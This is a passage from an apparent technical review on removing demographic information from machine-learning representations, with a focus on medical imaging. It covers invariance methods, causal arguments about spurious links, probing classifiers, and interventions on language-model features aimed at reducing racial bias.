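Class-conditional invariance succeeded except on Communities and Crime, where the equalized odds gap rose from 0.20 to 0.28. The test set has only 400 communities, and Parikh and colleagues attribute the rise to a subgroup of fewer than 80 of them. The gap's standard deviation across runs was 0.16, so the rise may be due to chance.

A larger problem is that the averages for class-conditional invariance on the tabular datasets disagree with the run-by-run results in the same paper. For Adult, the reported average equalized odds gap is 0.08, but the three runs have gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48. The individual runs for the Dutch census and the credit data show almost no improvement over unconstrained training, and those for COMPAS show only a small one. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, the X-ray results are the better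 evidence that the method works.

The equalized odds gap also depends on the threshold. The table uses the threshold that maximized TPR − FPR on validation data. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the gap for marginal invariance on Adult drops from 0.40 to 0.06, because the model then makes almost no positive predictions.

In a separate test, the team trained encoders on data with equal base rates and evaluated them on data with increasingly unequal ones. Under marginal invariance, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional invariance, the equalized odds gap stayed small (0.05 to 0.03), but the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32. This agrees with the proof, and someone who wanted parity would have been worse off with the class-conditional encoder. Like Asiaee and Aryan, the team changed the base rates by removing cases, so they did not test changes in how the outcome looks.

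### What matching within outcomes costs

Both kinds of invariance worsen calibration by group. Parikh and colleagues measured the average outcome minus the average score in each group, then took the difference between groups. On Adult, this calibration gap was 0.02 with unconstrained training, 0.15 with class-conditional invariance and 0.23 with marginal invariance. For edema, the class-conditional model overestimated women's risk by 5 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by 2.3, which would mislead a doctor who read the score as a probability. Equal error rates at one threshold can sometimes be achieved with calibrated scores, because this requirement is looser than matching the whole representation.

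Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, question whether calibration by group is worth keeping. Calibrating by group ties each group's scores to its base rate in the training data, so the calibration fails when the base rate changes. They propose calibrating every group to the same base rate instead. In the original clinic, code C's flag multiplies the odds of illness by eight, so at a common base rate of 20% a flag would mean a 67% chance of illness in both groups. Code C therefore satisfies their criterion exactly, even though the actual frequencies of illness among flagged patients are 77% in one group and 47% in the other.

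The experiments involved chest drains, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. In the training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. An ordinary network learned to rely on the drain. Among patients who broke the pattern, either with a collapsed lung and no drain or with a drain and no collapsed lung, its AUC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. Recalibrating patients with and without drains to a common base rate raised this to 0.73, but lowered the AUC among patients who fitted the pattern from 0.995 to 0.73. Patients get a drain because they have been diagnosed, so a model meant to find undiagnosed patients should not depend on it. But a real difference in disease rates between men and women is useful information about risk, and the experiments give no reason to discard it.

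Matching within outcomes can also hide differences in severity. Suppose that 150 of the 300 ill people in group 1 are severely ill, but only 20 of the 100 in group 2, and that Z includes a code for urgent cases. Class-conditional invariance requires the same share of ill people in each group to get that code. If the share is 50%, 30 mildly ill people in group 2 get the code. If it is 20%, 90 severely ill people in group 1 don't get it. Parikh and colleagues warn that the same value of Z then stands for different degrees of illness in different groups. The label "ill" doesn't record severity, so checking for equalized odds would not reveal the problem. A model can also equalize error rates by making predictions worse for the group that had more accurate predictions.

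Finally, training needs trustworthy labels, because the method compares people with the same recorded outcome. Suppose again that 300 people in the clinic's group 2 are ill but doctors recorded only 100 of them. A predictor that finds every ill person flags 200 of the 900 people in group 2 recorded as healthy, and none of the 700 in group 1. Its false positive rates, measured against the records, are 22% in group 2 and 0% in group 1, so class-conditional training would penalize it even though its predictions are correct. Zhao and colleagues also note that when treatment affects the outcome, adjusting for fairness on the recorded outcome may do harm, and that their method would then have to match people on the outcomes they would have had under a given treatment.

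Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal invariance to class-conditional invariance. Unreliable labels are one possible reason, because marginal matching compares the groups without using Y, so label errors cannot distort the comparison. Parikh and colleagues themselves suggest that marginal matching may help adapt a model to a new population where nobody has recorded the outcomes yet.

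## The case for removal only where the link is spurious

A model meant to find undiagnosed collapsed lungs should ignore chest drains, because doctors insert them only after a diagnosis. Some researchers apply the same reasoning to sex, race and age. They call a link between group and outcome spurious if it is an accident of the training data and will be absent where the model is used. Removing group information can then make the model more accurate. If the link persists, removal discards useful information. Jones and colleagues developed this position in their paper distinguishing the mechanisms of distribution shift, and tested it on medical images.

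### Causal diagrams

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. For an X-ray, D → X means that the disease (D) produces shadows on the image (X). Two variables can also be correlated when neither affects the other. They may have a common cause, or entry into the dataset may depend on both. If a clinic keeps records only of people who are ill or over 70, every younger person in its records is ill, even if age has no effect on illness.

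A diagram also shows which correlations vanish among people who are alike in some respect. In the chain A → D → X, group (A) and image (X) are correlated overall, but not among people with the same disease status (D). Conversely, two unrelated causes of a common effect can become correlated among people who share that effect. These rules show whether a feature should be independent of A in the whole population or only among people with the same outcome.

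Jones and colleagues split an image into disease features X_D, which the disease causes, and group features X_A, which group membership causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_D could be the pixels of the lesion and X_A the colour of the skin around it. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features add nothing to a prediction that already uses the disease features:

Pr(Y | X_D, X_A) = Pr(Y | X_D)

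An extra arrow from A can break this condition. It can lead to the disease D (a difference in prevalence), to the disease features X_D (a difference in presentation) or to the recorded label Y (a difference in annotation). For each kind of difference, *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives one medical example where a model should use the difference and one where it should not.

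| Difference | Legitimate example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (A → D) | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Some racial groups have worse access to dermatology clinics, which skews the disease rates in the clinics' data |
| Presentation (A → X_D) | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Doctors in some places refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of the disease |
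| Annotation (A → Y) | Doctors consider age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases | Software that extracts labels from written reports works better in English than in Spanish |

The two examples in each row can look identical in the data. Jones and colleagues suggest telling them apart by imagining an unbiased setting in which doctors will use the model, and asking whether the difference would persist there. Alzheimer's disease will still be more common in older patients, so ordinary training is appropriate. A model that cannot estimate age from a brain scan may even need age as an extra input.

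### Effective and harmless removal

The argument against removal on matching data compares two representations. Z_inv comes from an encoder with marginal invariance, and Z_un comes from unconstrained training. Jones and colleagues call removal effective if, in the training population, it takes away group information that ordinary training would have kept:

I(Z_un; A) > I(Z_inv; A) = 0

They call it harmless if, in the population where people use the model, the representation keeps everything that the input reveals about the outcome:

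I(Z_inv; Y) = I(X; Y)

The argument then runs in four steps.

1. The group features X_A reveal the group, so an invariant representation can depend only on the disease features X_D.
2. A well-trained unconstrained model uses exactly the features that help it predict Y. In unbiased training data those are the disease features, so its representation does not reveal the group either, and there is nothing to remove. Effective removal therefore requires biased training data.
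3. If the data in use are biased, the group features contain information about Y that the disease features lack. An invariant representation loses it. Harmless removal therefore requires unbiased data in use.
4. Removal that is both effective and harmless needs biased training data and unbiased data in use, so the two populations cannot be the same.

Jones and colleagues conclude that removal is futile if the goal is accuracy on data like the training data. This would explain why benchmarks that split one dataset at random into training and test data found no consistent advantage to removal. Their argument doesn't quantify the loss, as Zhao and Gordon's bound does when base rates differ, but it also covers differences in presentation and annotation.

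Step 2 assumes plenty of data. With too little, an ordinary model may rely on group features that have no predictive value, and a constraint that discourages this could improve accuracy even on unbiased data. Jones and colleagues doubt that this matters much for large models trained on large datasets.

### Whether the features can be separated

The first two steps assume that disease features contain no group information, which is false when prevalence differs. Suppose that every illness in the clinic example is clearly visible on the X-ray. The disease features then determine the outcome and the group features add nothing, so the data count as unbiased, although 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 are ill. An ordinary model that used only the disease features would flag 300 people in group 1 and 100 in group 2. Its representation would contain group information, contrary to step 2, because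 group affects illness and illness affects the image.

Step 1 also fails. Code M has marginal invariance, but it flags a ninth of the healthy people in group 2 and none of those in group 1. An encoder that used only the disease features would treat healthy people in both groups alike. With unequal base rates, such an encoder could give both groups the same distribution of Z only if Z were unrelated to illness. So an invariant representation that is still useful must come from an encoder that detects the group and compensates for it.

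When base rates differ, a shorter argument often gives the same conclusion. If a representation Z keeps everything about Y, the best possible risk score, Pr(Y = 1 | X), can be computed from it. If the input fully reveals either the outcome or the group, this score averages to the base rate within each group. Unequal base rates then give the score a different distribution in each group, so Z cannot be invariant.

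The conclusion can be wrong when base rates are equal. In Balunović and colleagues' toy problem, rotating one group's clouds of points hid the group and kept the outcome readable, so removal did no harm on a single population. But no removal can improve on the best predictor that uses all of X when the test data match the training data, so the practical advice hardly changes.

Jones and colleagues also note that training for invariance might not recover the disease features faithfully, even if an invariant representation had to depend on those features alone. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, add that proving it does would need reasonably strong assumptions. Sometimes there may be no separate disease features to recover. Makar and D'Amour give the example of heart conditions, which look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and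 adults.

### Tests on X-rays, skin and eyes

Jones and colleagues ran their experiments on five medical image datasets: two of chest X-rays, two of skin conditions and one of the back of the eye. The sensitive attributes were sex, age, race and skin type, which gave eleven dataset-attribute pairs. For each pair, they made three biased versions of the data by altering only group 1, which, depending on the attribute, was women, patients aged 60 or over, non-white patients or people with darker skin. They trained three kinds of network (ordinary, adversarial and class-conditional) on the original data and each biased version, with five random starts each, for 660 runs.

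The table gives the results for the adversarial network, compared with the ordinary one and tested on unaltered data.

| Training data | Change to group 1 | Effect of removal on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | None | About zero or a loss, in both groups |
| Presentation | Reduced sharpness in half of the ill patients' images | A gain for group 1 where the attribute was easy to detect |
| Prevalence | Half of the ill patients dropped | Little benefit |
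| Annotation | Half of the ill patients relabelled as healthy | Little benefit |

Removal substantially reduced accuracy for both groups where the attribute was hard to detect. The class-conditional network showed the same trends, so matching groups within each outcome did not avoid the problem.

The team measured how easy an attribute was to detect by the AUC of a network trained to predict it from the image. Jones and Glocker list AUCs of 0.64 for sex in the eye images, 0.72 for sex in one of the skin datasets, and at least 0.92 for every attribute in the X-rays. Averaged over the three kinds of bias, the effect of removal tended to be more favourable for attributes with a higher AUC. Kendall's tau, a measure of trend that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.600 for one group and 0.564 for the other. Eleven cases make 55 pairs, so these values mean that removal did better on the more detectable attribute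 in 44 pairs for one group and 43 for the other.

An identity from probability theory suggests why detectability matters:

Pr(Y | X) = Pr(Y | X, A = 0)·Pr(A = 0 | X) + Pr(Y | X, A = 1)·Pr(A = 1 | X)

If the image reveals the group, a model can learn a separate rule for each group, including any error in one group's labels. Otherwise, it learns an average across the groups. Suppose that an image implies a 60% chance of illness, but doctors recorded a quarter of the ill patients in group 1 as healthy. Among patients with such an image, the share labelled ill is then 60% in group 0 and 45% in group 1. With a cut-off of 50%, a model that can tell the groups apart misses the ill patients in group 1. If the groups are equally common, a model that cannot tell them apart predicts 52.5% for all these patients and flags both groups.

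*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* includes an experiment of this kind from *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023). After relabelling a quarter of the ill patients in group 1, the researchers found no statistically significant loss of accuracy for attributes that could be detected with an AUC below 0.9. Above that, group 1 lost more accuracy the easier the attribute was to detect. So when an attribute is hard to detect, ordinary training protects the mislabelled group to some extent, which leaves little harm for removal to correct. Jones and colleagues suspect that removal does damage in such cases because the features that reveal the group are entangled with those that reveal the disease.

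The trend could also come from differences between types of image. All six cases with an AUC above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five below it are images of skin or eyes. Any other difference between the two groups, such as dataset size or the difficulty of the diagnosis, could produce the same pattern. The eleven cases also come from only five datasets, so they are not independent.

The adversary's strength may also matter, because the team chose one setting for all datasets, and a setting that suits X-rays may be too strong for eye images. They made sure that the adversary could not predict the group well, but they report no separate probe of the finished representations. When Parikh and colleagues tried adversarial training on X-rays, a probe could still recover sex almost perfectly. They suspect that the benefits other researchers have reported come from failed removal that mildly regularizes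 the model, keeping it from fitting the training data too closely.

The test on matching data is also weaker than the theory it is meant to support. The team ran it only on unaltered images, which they treated as unbiased, and according to the theory, removal is already pointless on unbiased data. They did not test whether removal reduces accuracy when training and test data contain the same bias. They acknowledge that real datasets usually contain some bias already, and that injected bias is unlikely to be as complex as real bias.

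In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues had expected roughly the opposite. They thought removal might suit unfair differences in prevalence, and knew of no general remedy for unfair differences in presentation except better data. The reversal may be due to how they created the difference in presentation. They blurred images only for ill patients in group 1, so blur indicated both group and illness, and training the encoder to hide the group would discourage it from using blur. A real difference in presentation, such as more advanced disease at diagnosis, is harder to separate from the disease itself.

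### Which independence makes a model robust

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, started from the individual rather than the group. They wanted a predictor f that gives the same answer whatever a person's A had been:

f(X(0)) = f(X(1))

Here X(a) is the input the person would have had with A = a. Nobody observes both versions, so an engineer usually cannot train for this directly. But Veitch and colleagues proved that such a predictor must satisfy an independence condition, which depends on the causal diagram and can be tested in ordinary data.

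- If the outcome causes the input, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray, predictions must be independent of the group among people with the same outcome.
- If the input causes the outcome, and group and outcome have a hidden common cause, predictions must be independent of the group overall.
- If the input causes the outcome, and entry into the dataset depends on group and outcome, predictions must be independent of the group among people with the same outcome. This case also requires that the link be purely spurious.

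The conditions differ because the part of the input that the group does not affect relates to the group differently in each case. On an X-ray, that part is connected to the group only through the disease, so the connection disappears among people with the same disease status. When the input causes the outcome and a hidden cause affects both the group and the outcome, that part is unrelated to the group in the whole population. Comparing people with the same outcome would create a correlation between that part and the group, because the outcome depends on both the input and the hidden cause.

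The choice between marginal and class-conditional invariance thus depends on the causal diagram. Neither ensures that individual predictions would stay the same, because both concern whole distributions.

Veitch and colleagues also proved that, among predictors with individual invariance, the most accurate one in the training population remains the most accurate in a new population if the outcome causes the input, only the spurious link between group and outcome changes, and the overall base rate stays the same. When the input causes the outcome, the proof needs further assumptions. A predictor without this invariance may be more accurate in the new population, since invariance can exclude information that is useful in every population. If the link is purely spurious and the training data cover enough combinations of group and outcome, the invariant predictor also has the best worst-case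 performance.

They tested this on Amazon reviews, treating a review's star rating as the sensitive attribute. In one task, a language model predicted whether a product belonged to a clothing category, which affects what people write. In the other, it predicted whether readers voted a review helpful, which the text influences. On both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal direction gave the best accuracy when the link between rating and outcome changed. In the clothing task, the mismatched penalty, which penalized overall dependence on the rating, made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive adjectives for negative ones.

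### Pneumonia with a changing link to sex

Makar and D'Amour applied the first of these cases to X-rays. Let eₐᵧ be a model's error rate among people in group a with outcome y. Its overall error is

error = Σ_y Pr(Y = y)·[ Pr(A = 0 | Y = y)·e₀ᵧ + Pr(A = 1 | Y = y)·e₁ᵧ ]

If the error rates for each outcome are the same in both groups, the share of each group among the ill and the healthy doesn't affect the overall error rate. Code C from the clinic misses 20% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in either group. With 20% of all patients ill, its error is 12% however the illness is divided between the groups. Code M's error starts at 10% but would rise to 15.6% if all ill patients belonged to group 1 and all healthy ones to group 2, and would fall to zero in the reverse case. Class-conditional invariance keeps the error rate stable but doesn't always lower it.

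They tested each network on six populations. The share of women among pneumonia patients ranged from 10% to 95%, compared with 90% in the training data, and in each population men made up the same share of healthy people. The ordinary network had the highest AUC on data like the training data, but its AUC fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed.

A network trained with a marginal penalty came to rely on sex in the opposite direction. This is the same compensation seen in code M, where the encoder must detect the group to equalize its predictions. The weighted version of the penalty, which first makes pneumonia equally common in both sexes, did best on the populations least like the training data. It may have succeeded where plain marginal matching failed because the weights remove the spurious link before the matching is applied.

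Removing the attribute is not always the best fix, even when the link is purely spurious. In Kina and Petersen's experiments with chest drains, recalibrating an ordinary network's scores worked better than two methods that penalized information about drains in the representation. The network had kept useful signs of a collapsed lung, and its errors came mainly from how its last layers combined those signs with the drain. However, recalibration requires knowing which patients have a drain, and each test set had only 100 images.

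### Why the data seldom settle the diagram

An engineer who follows this approach must first decide which causal diagram is right. In the clinic, recorded illness rates of 30% and 10% could reflect a real difference between the groups. They could also arise because many ill people in group 2 never reached the clinic, or because doctors failed to record two thirds of that group's illness. Jones and colleagues argue in *No Fair Lunch* that, for any dataset, one can construct opposing causal models that fit equally well but require different methods.

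Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the arrows in a causal diagram from patterns of independence in the data. *Causal Humility* (2026) compares several on the Adult census data and finds that they differ substantially in how many arrows they draw, which way the arrows point and which paths connect sensitive attributes to income. One algorithm left much of the relevant structure undecided. A missing path between race and income also does not prove that race has no effect, because the diagram depends on the variables in the dataset and the algorithm's assumptions.

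The problem is worse for attributes that are easy to detect. If an X-ray already reveals a patient's sex, recording sex separately adds almost nothing to a prediction. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that the outcome then looks independent of the group given the input, whatever the causal structure, so an engineer can no longer use that pattern to choose between causal diagrams. Yet in the experiments on medical images, removal looked most promising for easily detected attributes.

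Veitch and colleagues therefore consider knowledge of the subject matter essential. Some of it is easy to supply, since any doctor knows that pneumonia causes the shadows and not the reverse. It is harder to tell whether a recorded difference in illness is real, and *No Fair Lunch* recommends involving a medical ethicist to judge whether a model should use that difference. If the labels are biased, the paper advises relabelling the data by one consistent rule, because correcting for the bias afterwards requires strong assumptions about how the errors arose.

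## The case for judging how group information is used

The methods so far are all meant to control how much group information Z contains. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) reject that aim in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* They conclude that an invariant representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and that a model does not violate fairness merely by containing group information. On this view, an engineer should find out how a model uses the information and judge that use.

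### From a successful probe to an unfair decision

The debate began with race in chest X-rays. After showing that networks could recognize race from the image, Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. They inferred this from two facts: race is recognizable, and earlier studies had found racial disparities in automated diagnosis. But to get from a successful probe to discrimination, one needs three separate claims:

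1. A probe can predict A from Z.
2. The predictor h uses that information.
3. This use is unfair.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why the first can hold without the second. Suppose that Z consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The disease model uses only their sum, while the patient's sex determines their difference and is unrelated to the sum. A probe that learns its own weights recovers sex perfectly from the same two numbers, yet sex plays no part in the diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues therefore call a successful probe necessary but not sufficient evidence of use. They compare it to a diagnostic test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

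Using group information can also be fair. A model that predicts breast cancer more often for women than for men reflects a real difference in risk, and few people would want it to ignore that difference.

Petersen and colleagues point out that saying a model "encodes" a sensitive attribute may mean only that its representation correlates with that attribute. In one of Gichoya and colleagues' datasets, the diagnostic labels alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.61, so even a model that output only the correct diagnoses would reveal something about race. In the heart ultrasound study, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, the race predictions also generalized poorly to another institution, so a probe's AUC may partly reflect one hospital's mix of patients.

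### What chest X-ray models encode and what they use

Glocker and colleagues looked for other explanations of the racial disparities. They trained networks on two large X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and set one threshold for all patients that gave an overall false positive rate of 20%. For the label "no finding", a false positive is a patient with a finding whom the model classifies as healthy. In MIMIC-CXR, this happened to 25% of Black patients with a finding and 19% of White patients with one.

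When the team resampled the test set to match the racial groups in size, age and disease prevalence, the rates changed from 25% and 19% to 21% and 20%. A network trained on CheXpert, whose patients are quite different, produced the original rates again on MIMIC-CXR. Both results suggest that the disparity came mostly from the makeup of the test data. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), however, resampling barely helped. The false positive rates were 15% for Black patients and 22% for White patients before, and 16% and 22% after. Training on a different dataset also can't rule out a bias that both datasets share.

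Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured use more directly. They studied six foundation models, which are large pre-trained networks that other people adapt to their own tasks, on 230,697 X-rays from one hospital. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its Z for each of ten findings. Then they took 24 patient attributes, from sex and race to heart failure, and did the following for each:

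1. Predict every number in Z from the attribute by linear regression.
2. Subtract these predictions from Z, which leaves a remainder Z̃. For an attribute with two groups, this in effect gives both groups the same average representation.
3. Train a new classifier for the finding on Z̃.
4. Compute dependence = AUC with Z − AUC with Z̃.

Sex was the easiest attribute to recover, with a probe AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUC for findings by less than 0.001 on average. Race (Black or White) had a probe AUC of 0.83 and a dependence of 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but had the highest dependence, 0.018.

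Dependence followed the clinical link between attribute and finding much more closely than it followed the probe AUC. Kim and colleagues measured this link by the odds ratio, the odds of the finding among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among the rest. The absolute value of its logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in dependence. For attributes with two groups, adding the probe AUC explained only another 0.6 percentage points. However, dependence on age was eight times as large as dependence on race, even though the two had almost the same average link to the findings. Kim and colleagues suggest that the link for race is concentrated in a few findings and comes largely from accompanying illnesses.

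Low dependence is also weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. The team trained a new classifier on Z̃, so the result for sex shows that a classifier doesn't need information about sex, but the original classifier may still have used it. AUC also detects some unfair uses poorly. If a classifier adds the same small amount to every woman's score, the ranking within each sex stays the same and the overall AUC may hardly change, but more women end up above the threshold.

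The models' performance did differ by race, and subtracting race from Z did not fix this. The gap in AUC between the best and worst of four racial groups averaged 0.071 across the six models, and removing race only reduced it to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) widened it to 0.079. Some of the gap may be chance, because some groups were small and the gap is never negative, so chance differences don't cancel out when averaged. Averaged over models and findings, the groups' AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

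### Why probes mislead in both directions

Kim and colleagues infer whether a model uses group information from what happens after that information is removed. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that this inference can fail because a probe for one attribute may also rely on features of the main task. The paper proves that this can happen even when the attribute's own features allow perfect prediction. It can happen because many classifiers seek the widest margin between two classes, and adding task features can widen that margin.

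In a small invented example, Z contains a group score and an illness score. The disease model uses only the illness score, so its predictions are always right and don't depend on the group score.

| Patients | Group score | Illness score | Illness score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, ill | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 1, healthy | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Group 2, ill | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| Group 2, healthy | −1 | −1 | 0 |

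The group score alone separates the groups with a margin of 1. The sum of the two scores separates them with a margin of 1.41, so a widest-margin probe gives both scores equal weight. An engineer removes the probe's direction from Z, keeping only the part at right angles to it. Each illness score becomes half the difference between the illness score and the group score.

After the removal, the disease model can no longer distinguish ill people in group 1 from healthy people in group 2, because both score 0. An auditor who saw its accuracy fall might wrongly conclude that it had relied on the group. Worse, the model now depends on the group when it had not before, since ill people score 0 in group 1 and 2 in group 2.

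Kumar and colleagues found the same failures in classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa. They trained the classifiers on text in which a concept never varied, so that the classifiers would ignore it. They then repeatedly removed the concept, using a new probe each time. One task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the concept and label were correlated in the data used for removal, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. On two Twitter tasks, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60%.

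A probe can also miss a concept that a model still uses. If negation words and contradictions go together in 80% of cases, a probe can predict negation with 80% accuracy just by detecting contradictions, even on a perfectly clean representation. After adversarial training, probe accuracy settled at roughly the level expected of a clean representation. But the classifier still did worse than a clean one on sentences that broke the pattern, so it was still relying on negation words. The proofs assume a frozen representation in which concept and task features are already separate, but the experiments do not.

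This problem affects Kim and colleagues' results unevenly. Heart failure often causes fluid in the lungs, so removing its signal probably removed signs of the findings too, and 0.018 may overstate how much the classifiers relied on heart failure as such. Kim and colleagues also say that dependence does not establish causal reliance. The problem gives less reason to doubt the results for sex and race, because removing too much would have made those numbers larger.

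Other tests can also give wrong results. The toolkit *ShortKit-ML* (2026) combines 13 methods for detecting shortcuts in medical image representations, and three of them always detected a shortcut in data that had none. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes checking whether a model's unfairness rises and falls with how strongly it encodes the attribute. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) also reports this link.

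### If only the group had changed

In principle, changing only a person's group and checking whether the output changes would directly test whether a model uses group information. Veitch and colleagues started from the condition that the output stays the same, which researchers call counterfactual invariance.

Counterfactual invariance differs from statistical independence between Z and the group. If illness is more common in one group, a model that responds only to signs of illness will have output that is correlated with the group, but changing only a patient's group would not change that output. Code M from the clinic example achieves independence only by treating the groups differently. Petersen and colleagues add that counterfactual invariance, unlike independence, would in theory hold under any change in the population.

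"Everything else" is hard to define for birth sex. It is easy for rotation, because anyone can rotate an X-ray and run the model again. But birth sex affects torso shape, tissue distribution, organ size and the appearance of some diseases. If all of these change, the woman's X-ray becomes a typical man's. Requiring the same output for both leads back to matching the groups' scores within each outcome, with the same drawbacks. If only some change, someone has to choose which, and needs a correct causal diagram and usually measurements of every variable in it. Petersen and colleagues knew of no medical imaging study that had done this.

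The test is even harder to apply to race, which Gichoya and colleagues define as a social, political and legal construct that combines how others see a person with how the person identifies. If only the patient's self-identification changed, the X-ray would stay the same, so any model that takes only the X-ray as input would pass. If everything that tends to go with race changed, including where the patient grew up and how easily they could see a doctor, the patient might have a different illness. Few people who ask whether a model uses race are asking about either of these changes.

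Petersen and colleagues suggest that encoding some group information could even help. A network might learn only the physiological differences that matter for a diagnosis and represent them on a continuous scale. It might then work better for mixed-race or nonbinary patients than a model that sorts everyone into fixed categories. They call this picture highly idealized.

### Interventions inside language models

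Researchers can also test how a model uses group information by changing its internal activity and seeing how its answers change. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to remove stereotypes from the language model Gemma-2-9B without removing its knowledge of demographics. They asked it to assign a race to each of 400 names labeled by race, and to each of 41 professions, for which there is no correct answer. They measured bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers for the professions and an even split among four races.

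They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They zeroed up to 100 features in each layer. When they chose the features that most affected the model's answers about names, bias fell 34.2%, from 0.910 to 0.599, and accuracy on names fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. When they chose the features that correlated most strongly with race, accuracy on names was 95.2% but bias rose by 23.6%, so the features that best indicated race were not the ones that produced the stereotyped answers.

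The result did not hold when the prompt or task changed. Removing race features increased bias and reduced accuracy when the prompt told the model to write the race before the word instead of after it. Using the first method on a task about the education that each profession requires raised bias by 75.5%, because the model increasingly answered "Bachelor". Even in the successful case, bias fell for engineers but rose for janitors. An even split among races is also a crude standard, since few real professions have one.

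Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, intervened on individual neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models read sentences from clinical notes that mentioned only a patient's language or country, and had to guess whether the patient was White, Black or Asian. Llama guessed "Asian" for 395 of 537 White patients. The researchers trained probes for race, searched the last four layers for neurons that push the model's activity in a probe's direction, and then made those neurons push the opposite way, five times as hard.

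Qwen then answered correctly for all of the patients it had misclassified, Mistral for 75% and Llama for about 80%. Qwen had made only 36 errors and Mistral 21, so their figures rest on very few cases. When the strength was raised to 20 times the original, 63% of Qwen's answers became unusable.

A neuron's activity did not show how much it affected the answers. In Llama, the neurons associated with indirect cues for Asian patients were more active than those associated with explicit words such as "Asian", but changing the neurons for explicit words had more effect. The test covers only misclassified patients, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the same intervention would make wrong. The task was to guess race, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether these neurons affect a diagnosis or a choice of treatment.

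### The next user

A supporter of removal can accept all these results and still object that auditing one predictor reveals little about the next. This concern was the original reason for changing the representation Z rather than the predictions, and Madras and colleagues' tests on new tasks supported it.

Kim and colleagues' own data support the objection. After they subtracted sex and race from Z, a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, because subtraction removes only linear patterns. They also tried a removal method that captures some nonlinear patterns. Sex and race still had the lowest dependence of the five attributes tested, but heart failure's dependence was only about five times theirs, down from at least twelve times. Kim and colleagues accept that a nonlinear classifier, or a network trained further, could use the information that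 remains.

The link with odds ratios also suggests that a new classifier could depend on sex even though the ten audited ones hardly did. If classifiers depend on an attribute because it is associated with the outcome, this could happen when the new outcome differs sharply between men and women. An auditor can't reliably calculate the new dependence from the earlier findings. Kim and colleagues fitted their formula to nine findings and used it to predict the tenth, repeating this for each finding, and it was more accurate than a simple average for only six of the ten.

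People supervising the model may also miss the problem. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), a linear probe on a foundation model recovered demographic information from 480 X-rays better than three experienced radiologists could.

How much the objection matters depends on who controls the predictor. A hospital that runs one fixed model can audit it on its own patients, and again after every update, but a company that publishes a representation for others to build on has no final predictor to audit. Gichoya and colleagues still recommended audits by race, sex and age over removal, because they doubted that anyone could isolate race in a medical image well enough to remove it.

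## Whether the attribute can be made unrecoverable

An attribute such as race is hard to isolate partly because the information may exist only in a combination of features. Two features can each be unrelated to race and still determine it together.

### Two harmless digits

Suppose that Z consists of two binary digits.

| | First digit | Second digit |
|---|---|---|
| Half of group 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The other half of group 1 | 1 | 1 |
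| Half of group 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The other half of group 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the two digits is 1 for exactly half of each group, so neither digit alone gives any information about the group. But the two digits match for everyone in group 1 and for nobody in group 2, so a vendor who compared them would know everyone's group. An engineer who checked the digits one at a time would miss this and approve both.

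Lechner and colleagues prove that, in some populations, every classifier built on one set of features satisfies equalized odds, and so does every classifier built on a certain extra feature, but some classifier that uses both violates it as badly as possible. In the example, if the digits are unrelated to illness, a vendor who flags everyone with matching digits flags all of group 1, ill or healthy, and nobody in group 2. Lechner and colleagues say that a similar result holds for demographic parity.

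The second digit does not have to be in Z. If a regulator releases only the first digit, Z has marginal invariance and every probe on it fails. But a lender whose own customer files contain the second digit can work out everyone's group, even though those files alone revealed nothing about it. With W for whatever else the vendor holds, the chain rule of information theory gives

I(Z, W; A) = I(Z; A) + I(W; A | Z)

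Marginal invariance makes the first term zero and places no limit on the second, which in this example is one full bit.

### Early failures

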